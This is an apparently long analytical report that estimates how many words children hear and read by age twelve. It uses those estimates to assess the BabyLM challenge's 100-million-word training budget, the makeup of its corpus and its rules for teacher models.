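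The average score was positive for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the 21 infants. It was 0.12 across pairs, meaning infants spent 12 percentage points more of their looking time on a picture when their mother named it. At 10 to 13 months the Tseltal infants averaged 0.13, compared with 0.055 for American infants in an earlier study with a similar task. At 14 to 16 months the Americans were slightly ahead, with 0.29 against 0.25. Foushee and Srinivasan did not design their experiment to compare the two groups, and the samples are small, but the results show no sign that the Tseltal infants were far behind.

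The infants could still have learned these nouns from the few words people addressed to them. The second experiment ruled this out by testing four respectful greetings that Tseltal adults use with each other. The right greeting depends on the other person's age and sex, and none is for infants. The infants saw two faces, such as an old woman and a young man, and heard their mother say the greeting for one of them.

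The results were less clear this time. Eleven of the 15 infants with usable pairs of trials had positive scores, averaging 0.14, but the average was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). A second analysis, which could use more of the trials, compared each infant's looking before and after the greeting. The odds of looking at the correct face rose by 30 percent, which was highly significant. However, the analysis counted looking time in slices of 20 milliseconds. An infant looking at a face in one slice will almost always be looking at it in the next, so the slices aren't independent and the analysis probably overstates how certain the result is.

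If the effect is real, infants can learn some words entirely by overhearing them, but they may not learn equally well from everything they overhear. Few words in adult conversation give infants as much help as Tseltal greetings do. The greetings are frequent, loud and ritualised, with a distinctive melody, and the person greeted normally replies, which gives an infant a reason to look at the right face.

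The evidence so far suggests that infants learn something from an overheard word, but less on average than from a word addressed to them. Most of this evidence comes from children under about two and a half. The objections about attention and topic weaken as children get older, and most of the words in a total that runs to adolescence come from those later years.

### The 30-million-word gap

The same disagreement about which words to count runs through a long dispute over rich and poor American families. From their hourly counts in professional, working-class and other homes, including those of families on public assistance, Hart and Risley estimated, as Brookings' *Talking with children matters* explains, that by age four the most advantaged children had heard roughly 30 million more words than the least advantaged. The main caregiver addressed an average of 2,153 words an hour to the child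 in the professional families and 616 in the families on public assistance. With Hart and Risley's 14-hour day, the calculation is:

- 2,153 − 616 = 1,537 words an hour
- 1,537 × 14 hours × 365 days × 4 years = 31.4 million words

(The difference happens to equal Frank's typical hourly rate.)

Four years of 14-hour days add up to 20,440 hours, so an error of 100 words per hour in the difference changes the gap by about 2 million words. The averages came from only 13 professional families and six families on public assistance.

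The Denver study, which used LENA, found a much smaller gap. Families in which the mother had a college degree averaged 14,848 adult words a day, and the other families averaged 11,975. That difference of 2,873 words a day adds up to 4.2 million over four years. Comparing the graduates only with mothers who had not finished high school raises the gap to 5.1 million. The Denver study and Hart and Risley measured different gaps, because the Denver figures include overheard speech, cover 12 hours a day instead of 14, and come from less extreme groups.

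The Denver researchers reproduced the 30-million-word gap only by ignoring education and comparing the most talkative 2 percent of families with the least talkative 2 percent. These differed by about 20,500 words over a 14-hour day, or 29.9 million over four years. The education groups also overlapped a lot. The researchers split the least educated and college-educated groups in half by how often adults and children took turns in conversation. The half of the least educated group with more turns averaged 451 a day, while the half of the college-educated group with fewer turns averaged 334.

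Sperry and colleagues challenged the original claim using home observations of 42 children in five communities. Bower's Science News article, *Huge ‘word gap’ holding back low-income children may not exist after all*, lists the communities as poor white families in South Baltimore, poor Black families in Alabama, working-class white families in Indiana and Chicago, and middle-class white families in Chicago. Observers began videotaping the children when they were 18 to 30 months old and stopped when they were 32 to 48 months old.

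The results depended heavily on the definition:

- **Speech to the child from the main caregiver:** The Alabama caregivers averaged 1,838 words an hour, about three times as many as Hart and Risley's families on public assistance. In the working-class and middle-class communities, the averages ranged from 1,048 to 1,491.
- **Speech to the child from all caregivers:** The totals rose by at least 17 percent in every community and by 58 percent in Alabama, to about 2,900 words an hour.
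- **Overheard speech:** Bower gives 3,203 words an hour for children in poor families and no more than about 2,500 elsewhere. Sperry's group suspected that the greater number of older siblings in the Alabama families explained part of the difference.

Golinkoff and colleagues replied that this was not a replication, because Sperry's study had no professional families at the top of the scale. They also argued that variation within an income group, which every study finds, doesn't rule out a difference between group averages. They rejected the widest definition because they did not think overheard speech helped young children learn. To show that the gap in skills was real, they cited tests of more than 250 children aged three to five, in which those from lower-income homes scored lower on vocabulary, grammar and learning new words.

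They also placed less weight on the word count. In one study they cite, the number of words parents used when a child was 18 months old predicted the child's vocabulary a year later. By 30 months, the variety of the parents' words was a better predictor than the number. In another study, back-and-forth conversation predicted brain activity during a listening task better than the amount of speech did. If this is right, two children with the same word count can have very different chances to learn.

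In reply, Sperry and colleagues agreed that including a professional group would have made the replication more complete, and that they had not measured the children's language skills or the quality of the speech. But they objected that overheard speech was not central to their argument. The Alabama figure of 1,838, based on Hart and Risley's own definition, was almost as high as that for the Kansas professionals. They concluded that income alone can't predict how much caregivers talk to children.

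That conclusion is well supported, because the poor communities differed so much from each other. The study can't show how poor families compare with professional ones, because it included no professionals and its samples were small. The hourly figures also look too high to be averages for a whole day. One caregiver in Alabama reportedly spoke 1,838 words an hour to the child, whereas LENA counted about 1,240 an hour from all the adults around children of college graduates in Denver. Short observation sessions probably raised the figures, as they did for Hart and Risley.

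For a training budget, the size of the income gap matters less than why researchers disagree about it. Two studies, each of about 40 American children, used the same definition of a word heard, but their counts for poor families differed threefold. Changing the definition also changed how the communities ranked.

### Children outside North American cities

Most research on children's input comes from cities in rich countries. Cristia's (2022) *A systematic review suggests marked differences in the prevalence of infant-directed vocalization* also covered other populations, and found that adults tended to speak less to infants in rural societies than in urban ones.

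The Tsimane', who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, have one of the lowest recorded rates of speech directed to children. *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* (Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019) used systematic behavioral observations to estimate that people spent less than one minute per daylight hour talking one-on-one to a child under four. Others present at the same time and place received about four times as much talk.

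To convert this into words, take one minute an hour as the upper limit, Dupoux's 0.4 seconds per word and a 12-hour day:

- 60 seconds ÷ 0.4 = 150 words an hour
- 150 × 12 hours × 365 days = 657,000 words a year

This is about a tenth of Frank's 6.7 million. The weakest assumption is how long a word lasts, because that figure did not come from Tsimane' speech. If Tsimane' words last 0.6 seconds on average, the total falls to 438,000. Some later estimates put directed speech at only half a minute an hour, which would halve either total.

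Foushee and Srinivasan cite a study in which people addressed 55 utterances an hour to toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village in Mexico, compared with 605 to toddlers in Chicago. Up to 80 percent of the utterances around the Mayan children were addressed to someone else. At that share, they would have heard a total of about 275 utterances an hour, fewer than half the number addressed to the Chicago children.

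The Chicago figure is suspiciously high, though, perhaps again because of the choice of hours. At Dupoux's 4.43 words per utterance, it comes to 2,680 words an hour, two and a half times the LENA count for all nearby adults in Denver.

Bunce and colleagues reduced this problem by using nearly the same method everywhere. They took one daylong recording from each of 69 children under about three, then drew short clips at random from across the day, totaling between 22.5 and 45 minutes per child. Annotators transcribed all the speech they could hear and marked whom each speaker was addressing. The table gives the average minutes per hour and converts directed speech to words a year using the same assumptions as for the Tsimane'.

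| Group | Speech to the child | Speech to adults | Directed words per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American English | 3.49 | 8.06 | 2.3 million |
| UK English | 3.69 | 4.38 | 2.4 million |
| Argentinian Spanish | 4.77 | 10.83 | 3.1 million |
| Tseltal (Mexico) | 3.54 | 11.08 | 2.3 million |
| Yélî Dnye (Rossel Island, Papua New Guinea) | 3.13 | 19.87 | 2.1 million |

The Tseltal children heard as much directed speech as the North Americans, although Foushee and Srinivasan had described the Tseltal rate as at least three times lower than comparable estimates from the United States and Canada. Part of that difference therefore seems to come from how researchers chose the North American recordings. Differences in method could also enlarge the rural–urban gap in a systematic review, because it has to combine studies that sampled in different ways.

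These results don't show that the groups are the same. The study included 29 North American children but only 10 in each of the other groups, and individual children varied widely. One North American child heard no directed speech in the sampled clips, while another heard about 10 minutes an hour. Agreement between annotators about whom a speaker was addressing ranged from slight to substantial, partly because the second annotator did not always speak the language of the recording.

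The number of talkers around a child also matters. The Rossel Island children had about six other talkers around them on average, while the North American children had fewer than two. When Bunce and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the Rossel Island rate of directed speech was significantly lower than the North American one. The two groups' totals were similar because the Rossel Island children had more people available to talk to them. A word budget depends on the unadjusted total, although the adjusted rate is useful for studying how adults behave.

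The groups differed more in how much speech the children overheard. Counting speech addressed to adults as well roughly doubles the UK total but multiplies the Rossel Island total by seven. These figures still leave out talk between children. An earlier analysis of the same Rossel Island recordings, cited in *Children Learn Best From Their Peers*, found 35.9 minutes of surrounding speech an hour instead of 19.87. For Tseltal, the earlier figure was 21.05 instead of 11.08. The estimates probably differ mostly because Bunce and colleagues did not count speech to other children or to mixed groups as adult-directed.

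Their data also affect estimates for American children. In the North American recordings, speech to the child averaged 30 percent of all speech addressed to either the child or adults. In the conversions, Dupoux assumed 62 to 64 percent. If 30 percent of the 4.6 million words in the Denver average were directed to the child, a child would hear 1.4 million directed words a year, instead of the 2.9 million implied by Dupoux's share. The 30 percent includes speech from siblings and leaves out speech to other children, so it doesn't correspond exactly to LENA's count, but it has the advantage of coming from random clips.

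### How little is enough

Tsimane' children grow up speaking Tsimane' even though people address so few words to them. Most of them can't make up the difference by reading later, because only about 18 percent of adults are literate, according to *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing*. Anthropologists have reported that in several other societies, children whom adults rarely speak to reach basic language milestones at similar ages to other children.

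Much of that evidence is descriptive, and the amount of directed speech may affect a child's vocabulary more than it affects the age at which the child first uses words or sentences. The low Tsimane' figure of 657,000 words a year covers only one-on-one speech. The 24 children whom Scaff and colleagues recorded also heard other talk, and their total could differ fourfold depending on how it was defined. Nobody has shown that a child could learn a language from the one-on-one speech alone.

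Even counting overheard speech, some children develop typically while hearing far fewer words than the American average. Typically developing children in the quietest Denver homes probably heard about 1.8 million words a year, compared with an average of 4.6 million. A budget based on what the average American child hears is therefore larger than the minimum a child needs.

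## Adding up the years to adolescence

The BabyLM organisers reached their budget by multiplying a yearly rate by an age. In the 2023 call for papers, Warstadt and colleagues took the range of 2 to 7 million words a year from the Denver study and chose age 12, the beginning of adolescence, as the cutoff:

- 2 million × 12 years = 24 million words
- 7 million × 12 years = 84 million words

Warstadt and colleagues then set the limit at 100 million words, explaining in the later findings paper that they had rounded up. The BabyLM challenge's website gives a slightly different calculation, with a cutoff at age 13 and a maximum of 91 million words, also rounded up to 100 million.

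The extra year makes little difference. The organisers' decision to start from the top of the range and then round up by 19 percent matters more. At the Denver mean of 4.6 million words a year, a child hears about 56 million by age 12, so the budget is 1.8 times the average. It is more than four times what a child at the bottom of the range hears.

The budget is therefore closer to the most words a child could hear by age 12 than to the number a typical child hears. That suits a contest that bars models from training on much more text than a child could have heard. But a model that needs all 100 million words to pass a test may need nearly twice as many as the average child hears by that age.

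For the smaller track, the organisers instead matched 10 million words to the first two to five years of life, which implies 2 to 5 million words a year. At 7 million a year, a child would reach 10 million at about 17 months.

Neither limit has changed since. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) still describes the larger one as a "human-sized" amount of data.

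### From age four to age twelve

The Denver recordings end at 48 months, so two thirds of the twelve-year total is extrapolated. Multiplying the yearly figure by 12 assumes that a ten-year-old hears as many words a day as a two-year-old.

The Denver recordings and the four data sets that Frank checked support a constant rate for young children. *The everyday speech environments of preschoolers with and without cochlear implants* found that older preschoolers heard adult speech in a larger share of the day's minutes than younger ones, with less of it concentrated in bursts. But speech can become more evenly spread without increasing, so this result doesn't show that the yearly total rises.

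None of these studies covers school age, when teachers talk to whole classes, other children talk for much of the day, and parents are absent for hours. The number of words a child hears from adults could fall while the number from all speakers rises.

The table shows how much this uncertainty matters. It keeps the Denver mean for the first four years and varies the rate for the next eight.

| Yearly rate from age 4 to 12 | Total by age 12 |
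|---|---|
| Half the early rate | 37 million |
| Same as the early rate | 56 million |
| One and a half times the early rate | 74 million |
| Twice the early rate | 93 million |

To reach 100 million words, the average child would have to hear about 10.2 million a year at the later rate, 2.2 times the early one. School alone is unlikely to make up the difference. If a school year has 180 six-hour days, a child spends 7,560 hours at school between the ages of 5 and 12. To add the missing 44 million words, the child would have to hear about 5,900 more words in each of those hours than in an average hour in Denver. At 0.4 seconds a word, someone would have to be talking for 77 percent of the school day.

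A more modest assumption is that children hear twice as many words per hour at school as in the Denver recordings. This adds 1.1 million words a year and brings the total at age 12 to about 64 million.

### Why the count stops at twelve

The call for papers gives no reason for choosing the beginning of adolescence. One possible reason is the idea of a critical period, after which people find it harder to learn a language fully. The linguist Eric Lenneberg argued in 1967 that this period ends around puberty. But children can learn most of a language's grammar long before then.

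Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* that children have learned the main word classes, word order and core rules for word forms before they turn three. At that age they know at most about 1,000 word types.

Harder rules take a few more years. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, collected the ages at which experiments find that English-speaking children know four rules that linguists often describe as hard to learn from ordinary speech:

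- **Limits on question words:** A speaker can't ask "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?", even though the intended meaning is clear.
- **"Wanna":** "Who do you want to laugh?" can't become "Who do you wanna laugh?"
- **Yes/no questions:** "The man who can swim will leave" becomes "Will the man who can swim leave?", because the question moves the main verb's "will" and not the first auxiliary in the sentence.
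- **Reflexives:** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to refer to the girl.

The next table converts these ages into words heard, at the Denver mean and at the top of the organisers' range.

| Rule | Age at which children show knowledge of it | Words heard at 4.6 million a year | Words heard at 7 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some limits on question words | 3 years | 14 million | 21 million |
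| "Wanna" | 3 years 11 months | 18 million | 27 million |
| Yes/no questions | 4 years 7 months | 21 million | 32 million |
| Reflexives, with near-adult accuracy | About 6 years | 28 million | 42 million |

Experiments detected the knowledge at these ages, so some children may have had it earlier. A model that learns one of these rules only after 100 million words needs at least twice as much language as a child who hears words at the higher rate.

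Researchers who simulate the learning of particular rules often stop earlier for this reason. *Performance and competence intertwined* (2025) studies the stage when English-speaking toddlers leave out subjects, as in "want cookie", and gives its simulated learners sentences only until their fifth birthday. It also adjusts the number of sentences for how much children sleep at different ages.

Yang and colleagues point out that researchers usually train models on at most 10 million words or on 100 million, although the most relevant range for early grammar is 10 to 50 million. They therefore built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words to represent children up to age five, and one of 100 million for early adolescence.

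A later cutoff makes more sense for other skills. Children keep learning vocabulary throughout their school years, and BabyLM also tests models on understanding written language, including tasks far too hard for a five-year-old. Twelve years of input is a reasonable comparison for those tasks. But a single budget can't match both the age when children can form a question and the age when they can follow a written argument.

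### How much reading adds

The sum behind the budget leaves out everything a child reads alone. (A parent reading aloud is an adult speaking nearby, so LENA already counts those words.)

One of the most detailed estimates of children's own reading comes from Illinois. In *Growth in Reading and How Children Spend Their Time Outside of School*, Anderson, Wilson and Fielding (1986) asked 155 fifth graders, who would have been about ten or eleven, to record their activities outside school. The children filled in a form for each day, over 8 weeks in one school and 26 in another. The researchers counted reading time only if the child could name the book or its author, or the topic of an article. They also measured each child's reading speed and multiplied it by the child's average daily reading time to estimate how many words the child read in a year.

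The median child spent 9.2 minutes a day reading books, newspapers and magazines, and read about 601,000 words a year. Books accounted for 4.6 of those minutes. Children at the 98th percentile spent more than an hour a day reading and read 4.7 million words a year, about as many as the average Denver child hears.

The table shows how reading affects the total at age 12 if children read at these rates for the five years from age 7 to 12.

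| Amount of reading in fifth grade | Words read per year | Words read by age 12 | Total with speech at the Denver mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 51,000 | 0.3 million | 56 million |
| Median | 601,000 | 3.0 million | 59 million |
| 90th percentile | 2.4 million | 11.8 million | 67 million |
| 98th percentile | 4.7 million | 23.7 million | 79 million |

Reading adds about 5 percent for the median child and more than 40 percent for the keenest readers. The five-year assumption is probably generous for the keen readers, because interviews with 16 of the children and their parents suggested that most frequent readers had started in third or fourth grade. But the figures leave out comics and reading done at school.

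The word counts are also less certain than the minutes, because any error in a child's reading speed compounds errors in the recorded time. Children at the larger school returned only 48 percent of the forms. The sample read better than the national average, so a representative group might have read less.

More recent figures suggest that the distribution of reading time has not changed much. In Renaissance's *The magic of 15 minutes* (2021), more than half of the students read for less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than one in five averaged half an hour or more. In Illinois, the 60th percentile was 15.1 minutes and the 80th was 27.9, counting comics. Renaissance, which sells reading software to schools, did not measure reading in the same way as the Illinois study.

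Landauer and Dumais assumed about 3,500 words of reading a day, or 1.3 million a year, which is twice the Illinois median. Much of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median. A few heavy readers pull the Illinois average up to 14.8 minutes a day, or roughly 970,000 words a year at 180 words a minute.

### What screens might add

Words from screens are harder to estimate. Anderson and colleagues recorded how long children watched television but not how much speech the programmes contained. Only 10 percent of their fifth graders watched 25 hours or more a week.

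A rough calculation needs an assumption about how much talk an hour of television contains. Continuous speech at 0.4 seconds a word comes to 9,000 words an hour. If someone is speaking for half of the time, a child hears 4,500:

- 10 hours a week × 52 weeks × 4,500 = 2.3 million words a year
- 25 hours a week × 52 weeks × 4,500 = 5.9 million words a year

Between the ages of 5 and 12, this adds 16 million words for the first child and 41 million for the second. With average speech at home, the second child would reach about 97 million. The rate of 4,500 is a guess, and halving it would halve the added words. Still, a moderate viewer could easily hear more words from a screen than the median child reads.

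*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) argues that words on television may matter less for development than words from a parent, who often points at things or looks at them with the child. BabyLM's corpus includes subtitles, but the calculation used to set its size leaves out words from screens.

Adding 41 million words of television would make 100 million look like a good estimate for some twelve-year-olds. But the Denver study deliberately excluded television speech, and the children would have heard most of those words after they had learned the grammar in the table above.

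### Upper and lower bounds

Frank (2023) proposed rough bounds on how many words children hear in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. His upper bound for speech is about 1 million words a month, or 12 million a year. He describes it as soft, and it draws partly on Dupoux's conversions, some of which look too high. His lower bound, for children who grow up with little language around them, is about 100,000 words a month, or 1.2 million a year.

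For literate people, Frank added reading. Someone who reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words each, gets through at least 10 million words a year. If a twenty-year-old has kept this up for 10 to 15 years, the calculation is:

- speech: 12 million × 20 years = 240 million words
- reading: 10 million × 10 to 15 years = 100 to 150 million words
- total: 340 to 390 million words

Frank rounds this to 400 million. The reading estimate is very high, even for an upper bound. Ten million words a year takes 2 hours and 17 minutes a day at 200 words a minute, and is more than twice what Illinois fifth graders at the 98th percentile read. Few people read that much every year from childhood, although adults read faster than ten-year-olds.

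The table below gives the total amount of speech children have heard by four ages. It uses Frank's two bounds, the Denver mean, and the rate from Frank's 2026 study, and assumes that each rate stays constant. The totals exclude reading and screens.

| Words per year | Source of the rate | Age 3 | Age 5 | Age 12 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | Frank's lower bound | 4 million | 6 million | 14 million | 24 million |
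| 4.6 million | Denver mean | 14 million | 23 million | 56 million | 93 million |
| 6.7 million | Frank's 2026 rate | 20 million | 34 million | 81 million | 135 million |
| 12 million | Frank's upper bound | 36 million | 60 million | 144 million | 240 million |

At age 12, the highest total is ten times the lowest, and 100 million words falls between the totals for Frank's 2026 rate and his upper bound. At the Denver mean, a child reaches 10 million words shortly after turning two and 100 million at age 21. At Frank's 2026 rate, a child reaches those totals at about 18 months and nearly 15 years, and at the upper bound, at 10 months and 8 years. At the lower bound, a child needs more than eight years to reach 10 million words and would not reach 100 million until age 83.

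Individual recordings also vary widely. *Growing Up in a Digital World* reports LENA counts for 84 two-year-olds, averaging 17,267 adult words a day and ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. Multiplied by 365, the average is 6.3 million a year and the range is 1.5 to 12.6 million, close to the full distance between Frank's bounds. Some of that spread is day-to-day noise, but the group's average was 36 percent higher than Denver's, so the choice of sample matters even when researchers use the same recorder.

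Estimates differ widely on what share of children would hear 100 million words by age 12. A child would need to hear an average of 8.3 million a year, or about 22,800 a day. If the Denver families' averages are normally distributed, only about 1 percent of the families reach that rate. With the rate and spread in Frank's 2026 study, about a third of children would reach 100 million, even though his figure counts only speech addressed to them. Both calculations assume that differences between families at age two last until age 12, which none of these recordings can confirm.

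The lower figure is better supported for American homes like those in Denver, because Frank's rate probably overstates the average over a whole day. By that estimate, 100 million words is well above average but still possible for a child in an exceptionally talkative family, or for one who also reads or watches television a lot.

### Why published figures disagree

Papers on language models cite very different totals, often without showing the calculation. Most of these totals are a yearly rate multiplied by an age, so readers can work out where they differ.

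| Source | Words per year | Counts up to age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues, call for papers | 2–7 million | 12 | 24–84 million |
| BabyLM website | Up to 7 million | 13 | Up to 91 million |
| Warstadt and Bowman | 10 million | 10 | 100 million |
| Yang and colleagues, citing Hart and Risley | 3–11 million | 5 | 15–55 million |
| Yang and colleagues, citing the Denver study | 2–7 million | 5 | 10–35 million |
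| Yang and colleagues, citing Frank | 1.2–12 million | 5 | 6–60 million |

Estimates of the total vary widely with the assumed rate and daily hours of speech. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018), which models how people learn word meanings, uses two scenarios. One assumes 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, which gives 142 million words over the period of acquisition, and the other assumes 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day, which gives 32 million. Both totals correspond to 18 years of input. If the period ended at age 12, they would be 95 million and 21 million.

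Vázquez Martínez and colleagues say in one passage that a child learning English receives about 10 million words a year, and in another, citing Hart and Risley, that children learn basic grammar from "at most" about 10 million. The second wording fits the data much better, because 10 million is close to the average for only the most talkative group of families in Hart and Risley's study. With a 14-hour day, their hourly rates come to 11.0 million words a year for the professional families and 3.1 million for those on public assistance.

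A much older calculation, in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, gives a similar ceiling without using any recordings. It assumes ten utterances a minute for ten hours a day, which means a child can have heard at most 11 million utterances by age five. At Dupoux's 4.43 words per utterance, that is 49 million words, or 9.7 million a year.

Frank's 10 million words a year, by contrast, covers only what a keen reader gets from books, and speech would add to it. The 10 million words in BabyLM's smaller track are a total for several years. The phrase "10 million words" in a paper could refer to any of these amounts.

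Two studies can also give nearly the same total for children of different ages. Hart and Risley's rate for professional families gives 55 million words by age five, and the Denver mean gives 56 million by age 12. A researcher could therefore cite a well-known study to describe a 55-million-word corpus as the experience of either a five-year-old or a twelve-year-old.

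## From a word count to a training corpus

A limit of 100 million words restricts the amount of training text but not the kind, so tax law could meet it as easily as bedtime stories. The BabyLM organisers therefore publish training text that they describe as developmentally plausible, meaning that both its size and its kind of language should resemble what a child encounters. They enforce the size, but the kind of language has been only a recommendation since 2024, when they began letting entrants choose their own text.

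### What the corpus contains

In 2023 the organisers released 98 million words from ten sources. The 2026 corpus is almost the same size but draws on six sources. The table gives word counts in millions, taken from the 2023 call for papers by Warstadt and colleagues and the 2026 call by Choshen and colleagues.

| Source | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES, conversations with young children | 4.2 | 28.4 |
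| British National Corpus, conversation | 8.2 | 7.6 |
| Switchboard, telephone calls | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSubtitles, film and television subtitles | 31.3 | 21.8 |
| QED, educational video subtitles | 10.2 | – |
| Project Gutenberg, out-of-copyright books | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| Two other collections of children's books | 8.8 | – |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | – |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Total | 98.0 | 98.8 |

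CHILDES is the main public archive of transcribed conversations with children. Its share of the corpus rose from about 4 percent in 2023 (5 percent in the organisers' table) to 29 percent in the current version. The share from film and television subtitles fell from nearly a third to 22 percent.

Most of this change dates from the second year. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *[Call for Papers] The 2nd BabyLM Challenge*, replaced the QED subtitles, which were of poorer quality than they had hoped, with more of CHILDES. They wrote that the other sources kept their relative proportions, but their table shows that ordinary Wikipedia disappeared, film subtitles shrank by about a third, and Project Gutenberg's contribution nearly tripled and now consisted of children's stories.

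The organisers mix sources because there isn't enough transcribed speech to children. All the English text in CHILDES, about 29 million words, would fill less than a third of the budget. The 2023 findings paper by Warstadt and colleagues gives a lower figure of fewer than 10 million words of transcribed child-directed speech. The two figures probably count different things. CHILDES transcripts record both sides of a conversation, so some of those words may be the children's own.

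Warstadt and colleagues also had a reason to want speech that was not directed at children. The Denver estimate behind the budget includes adult talk that children only overhear, so a corpus of child-directed speech alone would not match it.

### How closely the mixture resembles a child's experience

The next table compares both corpora with a rough total for an average American twelve-year-old. The total combines an estimated 56 million words of speech at the Denver average, 16 million from television, assuming ten hours a week after the age of five, and 3 million from the child's own reading, based on the Illinois median.

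| Kind of language | 2023 corpus | 2026 corpus | Average twelve-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 14% | 37% | 74% |
| Film, television and video | 42% | 22% | 22% |
| Written text | 44% | 41% | 4% |

The 2026 corpus is closer to the child's figures in the first two rows, although the television figure is a rough guess. Its share of written text is still about ten times too high. Even for a child in the top 2 percent of readers, written text would make up only about a quarter of the total. The children's stories could partly stand for books that parents read aloud, which LENA counts as speech. But at 150 words a minute, reading all 25.5 million words of them aloud would take 39 minutes every day for twelve years.

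Warstadt and colleagues pointed out that about 56 percent of the 2023 corpus was transcribed or scripted speech, whereas most standard training text was written to be read. However, three quarters of that speech came from subtitles, and *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) notes that fictional dialogue has fewer hesitations, false starts and pauses than real conversation. The share of speech in the corpus has barely risen since 2023, to 59 percent, but most of it is now conversation.

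Jumelet and colleagues put the child-oriented share of the English corpus at 39 percent in the first year and 70 percent in the second. The second figure equals the combined shares of CHILDES, the children's stories and Simple English Wikipedia. Without Simple English Wikipedia, it would be about 55 percent.

The difficulty of the text suits a child near the end of the twelve years. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) applied a standard readability formula, based on sentence and word length, to the 2023 corpus and placed it between fifth and sixth grade, or roughly ages 10 to 12. The average sentence had 15.9 words, while Dupoux's conversions assume 4.43 words per utterance in a better-off family.

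This is a bigger problem for the smaller corpus. The organisers matched 10 million words to the first two to five years of life, but in 2023 they made that corpus by sampling about a tenth of the large one. A quarter of it was therefore encyclopedia articles, and only 440,000 words were child-directed speech. If 30 percent of the speech around an average Denver child is addressed to her, she hears that many child-directed words in about four months.

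### Toxic text and its removal

Trhlik and colleagues found another mismatch while studying whether small models could stand in for larger ones in research on social bias. They compared the 2023 BabyLM corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training data, which consisted of Wikipedia articles and books. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.12 percent of the BabyLM sentences as toxic and 0.55 percent as hate speech, compared with 0.95 and 0.34 percent in the BERT text. To check whether the classifiers were oversensitive to short, blunt sentences, they read 200 of the flagged sentences. The vast majority were toxic, with slurs or highly aggressive language.

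The researchers then cleaned the corpus in two ways and trained a new model on each version. In the first, the language model Llama-3.3-70B rewrote the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning, and the researchers discarded the 0.42 percent that it couldn't fix. The resulting model scored slightly higher on language tests and was slightly less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences. In the second, they deleted the toxic sentences, which reduced bias much more but lowered the test scores a little. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered the scores equally but reduced bias less, so the larger drop in bias came from removing toxic text and not from shrinking the corpus.

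The organisers released a cleaned corpus for 2026, partly because models trained on the official text had produced hate speech in 2025 while practising conversation with a larger model. Choshen and colleagues followed Trhlik and colleagues' procedure but did not specify which of the two methods they used. If they chose rewriting, a large language model wrote about 3 percent of the sentences.

Cleaning makes the corpus safer to use, but not necessarily more realistic. A corpus without swearing or arguments leaves out speech that many children overhear at home.

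### What entrants may use

The contest's two main tracks are Strict, which allows a corpus of up to 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which allows up to 10 million. The other rules have changed considerably.

| Year | Text | Images | Help from other models | Limit on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Official corpus; free choice in a Loose track | Loose track only | Generated text in the Loose track, if the generator also kept to the budget | None |
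| 2024 | Free choice within the budget | Separate track | Allowed if the helper's training text counts toward the budget | None |
| 2025 | Free choice | Separate track | Approved teachers in an Interaction track | Ten times the budget |
| 2026 | Free choice; new Multilingual track | Allowed in both main tracks | Approved teachers in both main tracks | Ten times the budget |

In 2023, entrants in the main tracks had to train on a fixed corpus. This made entries easy to compare, but entrants could not test whether better text produces a better model. Choshen and colleagues dropped the requirement in 2024 and asked anyone who built a new corpus to document its contents. An entry's training text may therefore match a child's experience only in the number of words.

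For models that learn from pictures, the organisers suggest a corpus with 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Captions average about 45 words in one of its two image collections and about 10 in the other. The budget covers only words, and in 2025 entrants could use an unlimited number of images, according to ACL's *The First BabyLM Workshop* (2025).

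*BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Interaction track, which brought in teacher models so that models could learn from feedback as well as from reading. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A student model reads the first 256 tokens of a passage and writes a continuation. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then corrects the continuation's grammar and makes it more coherent and relevant. The student trains on the corrected version and learns to prefer it to its own continuation.

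A child also speaks and gets replies, so this is arguably more realistic than reading alone. But the teacher could give away far more than a parent can, and the 2026 rules for the Strict track limit it in several ways:

- The teacher must come from an approved list. In 2025 the list had three Llama models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and any language model with fewer than 1 billion.
- The student may read at most 100 million words, including everything the teacher writes.
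- The student may write at most 100 million words for the teacher to read.
- A teacher that gives numerical scores may give at most 100 million of them.
- The student may not use the teacher's tokenizer, weights, internal states or output probabilities.

In Strict-Small, each limit of 100 million becomes 10 million.

The ban on output probabilities rules out most distillation, in which a student model learns to copy the probability a teacher model gives to each possible next word. These probabilities carry much more information than the single word the teacher outputs. An entrant can still use them by counting the teacher's training text toward the budget, but this is impossible in practice with a large teacher. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which, at 0.78 words per token, is more than 100,000 times the limit.

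The separate image and teacher tracks ended in 2026 because they attracted too few entries. No Interaction-track entry had beaten the best text-only entries, and no image-track entry had beaten the organisers' own models.

A teacher model can also pass on a great deal through ordinary text. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) used a large language model to summarise the official English corpus and translate it into Dutch and Chinese for the Multilingual track. Their entry ranked first when they submitted it. Its training text was meant to fit the word budget, but the model that wrote the summaries had learned from far more text than any child hears.

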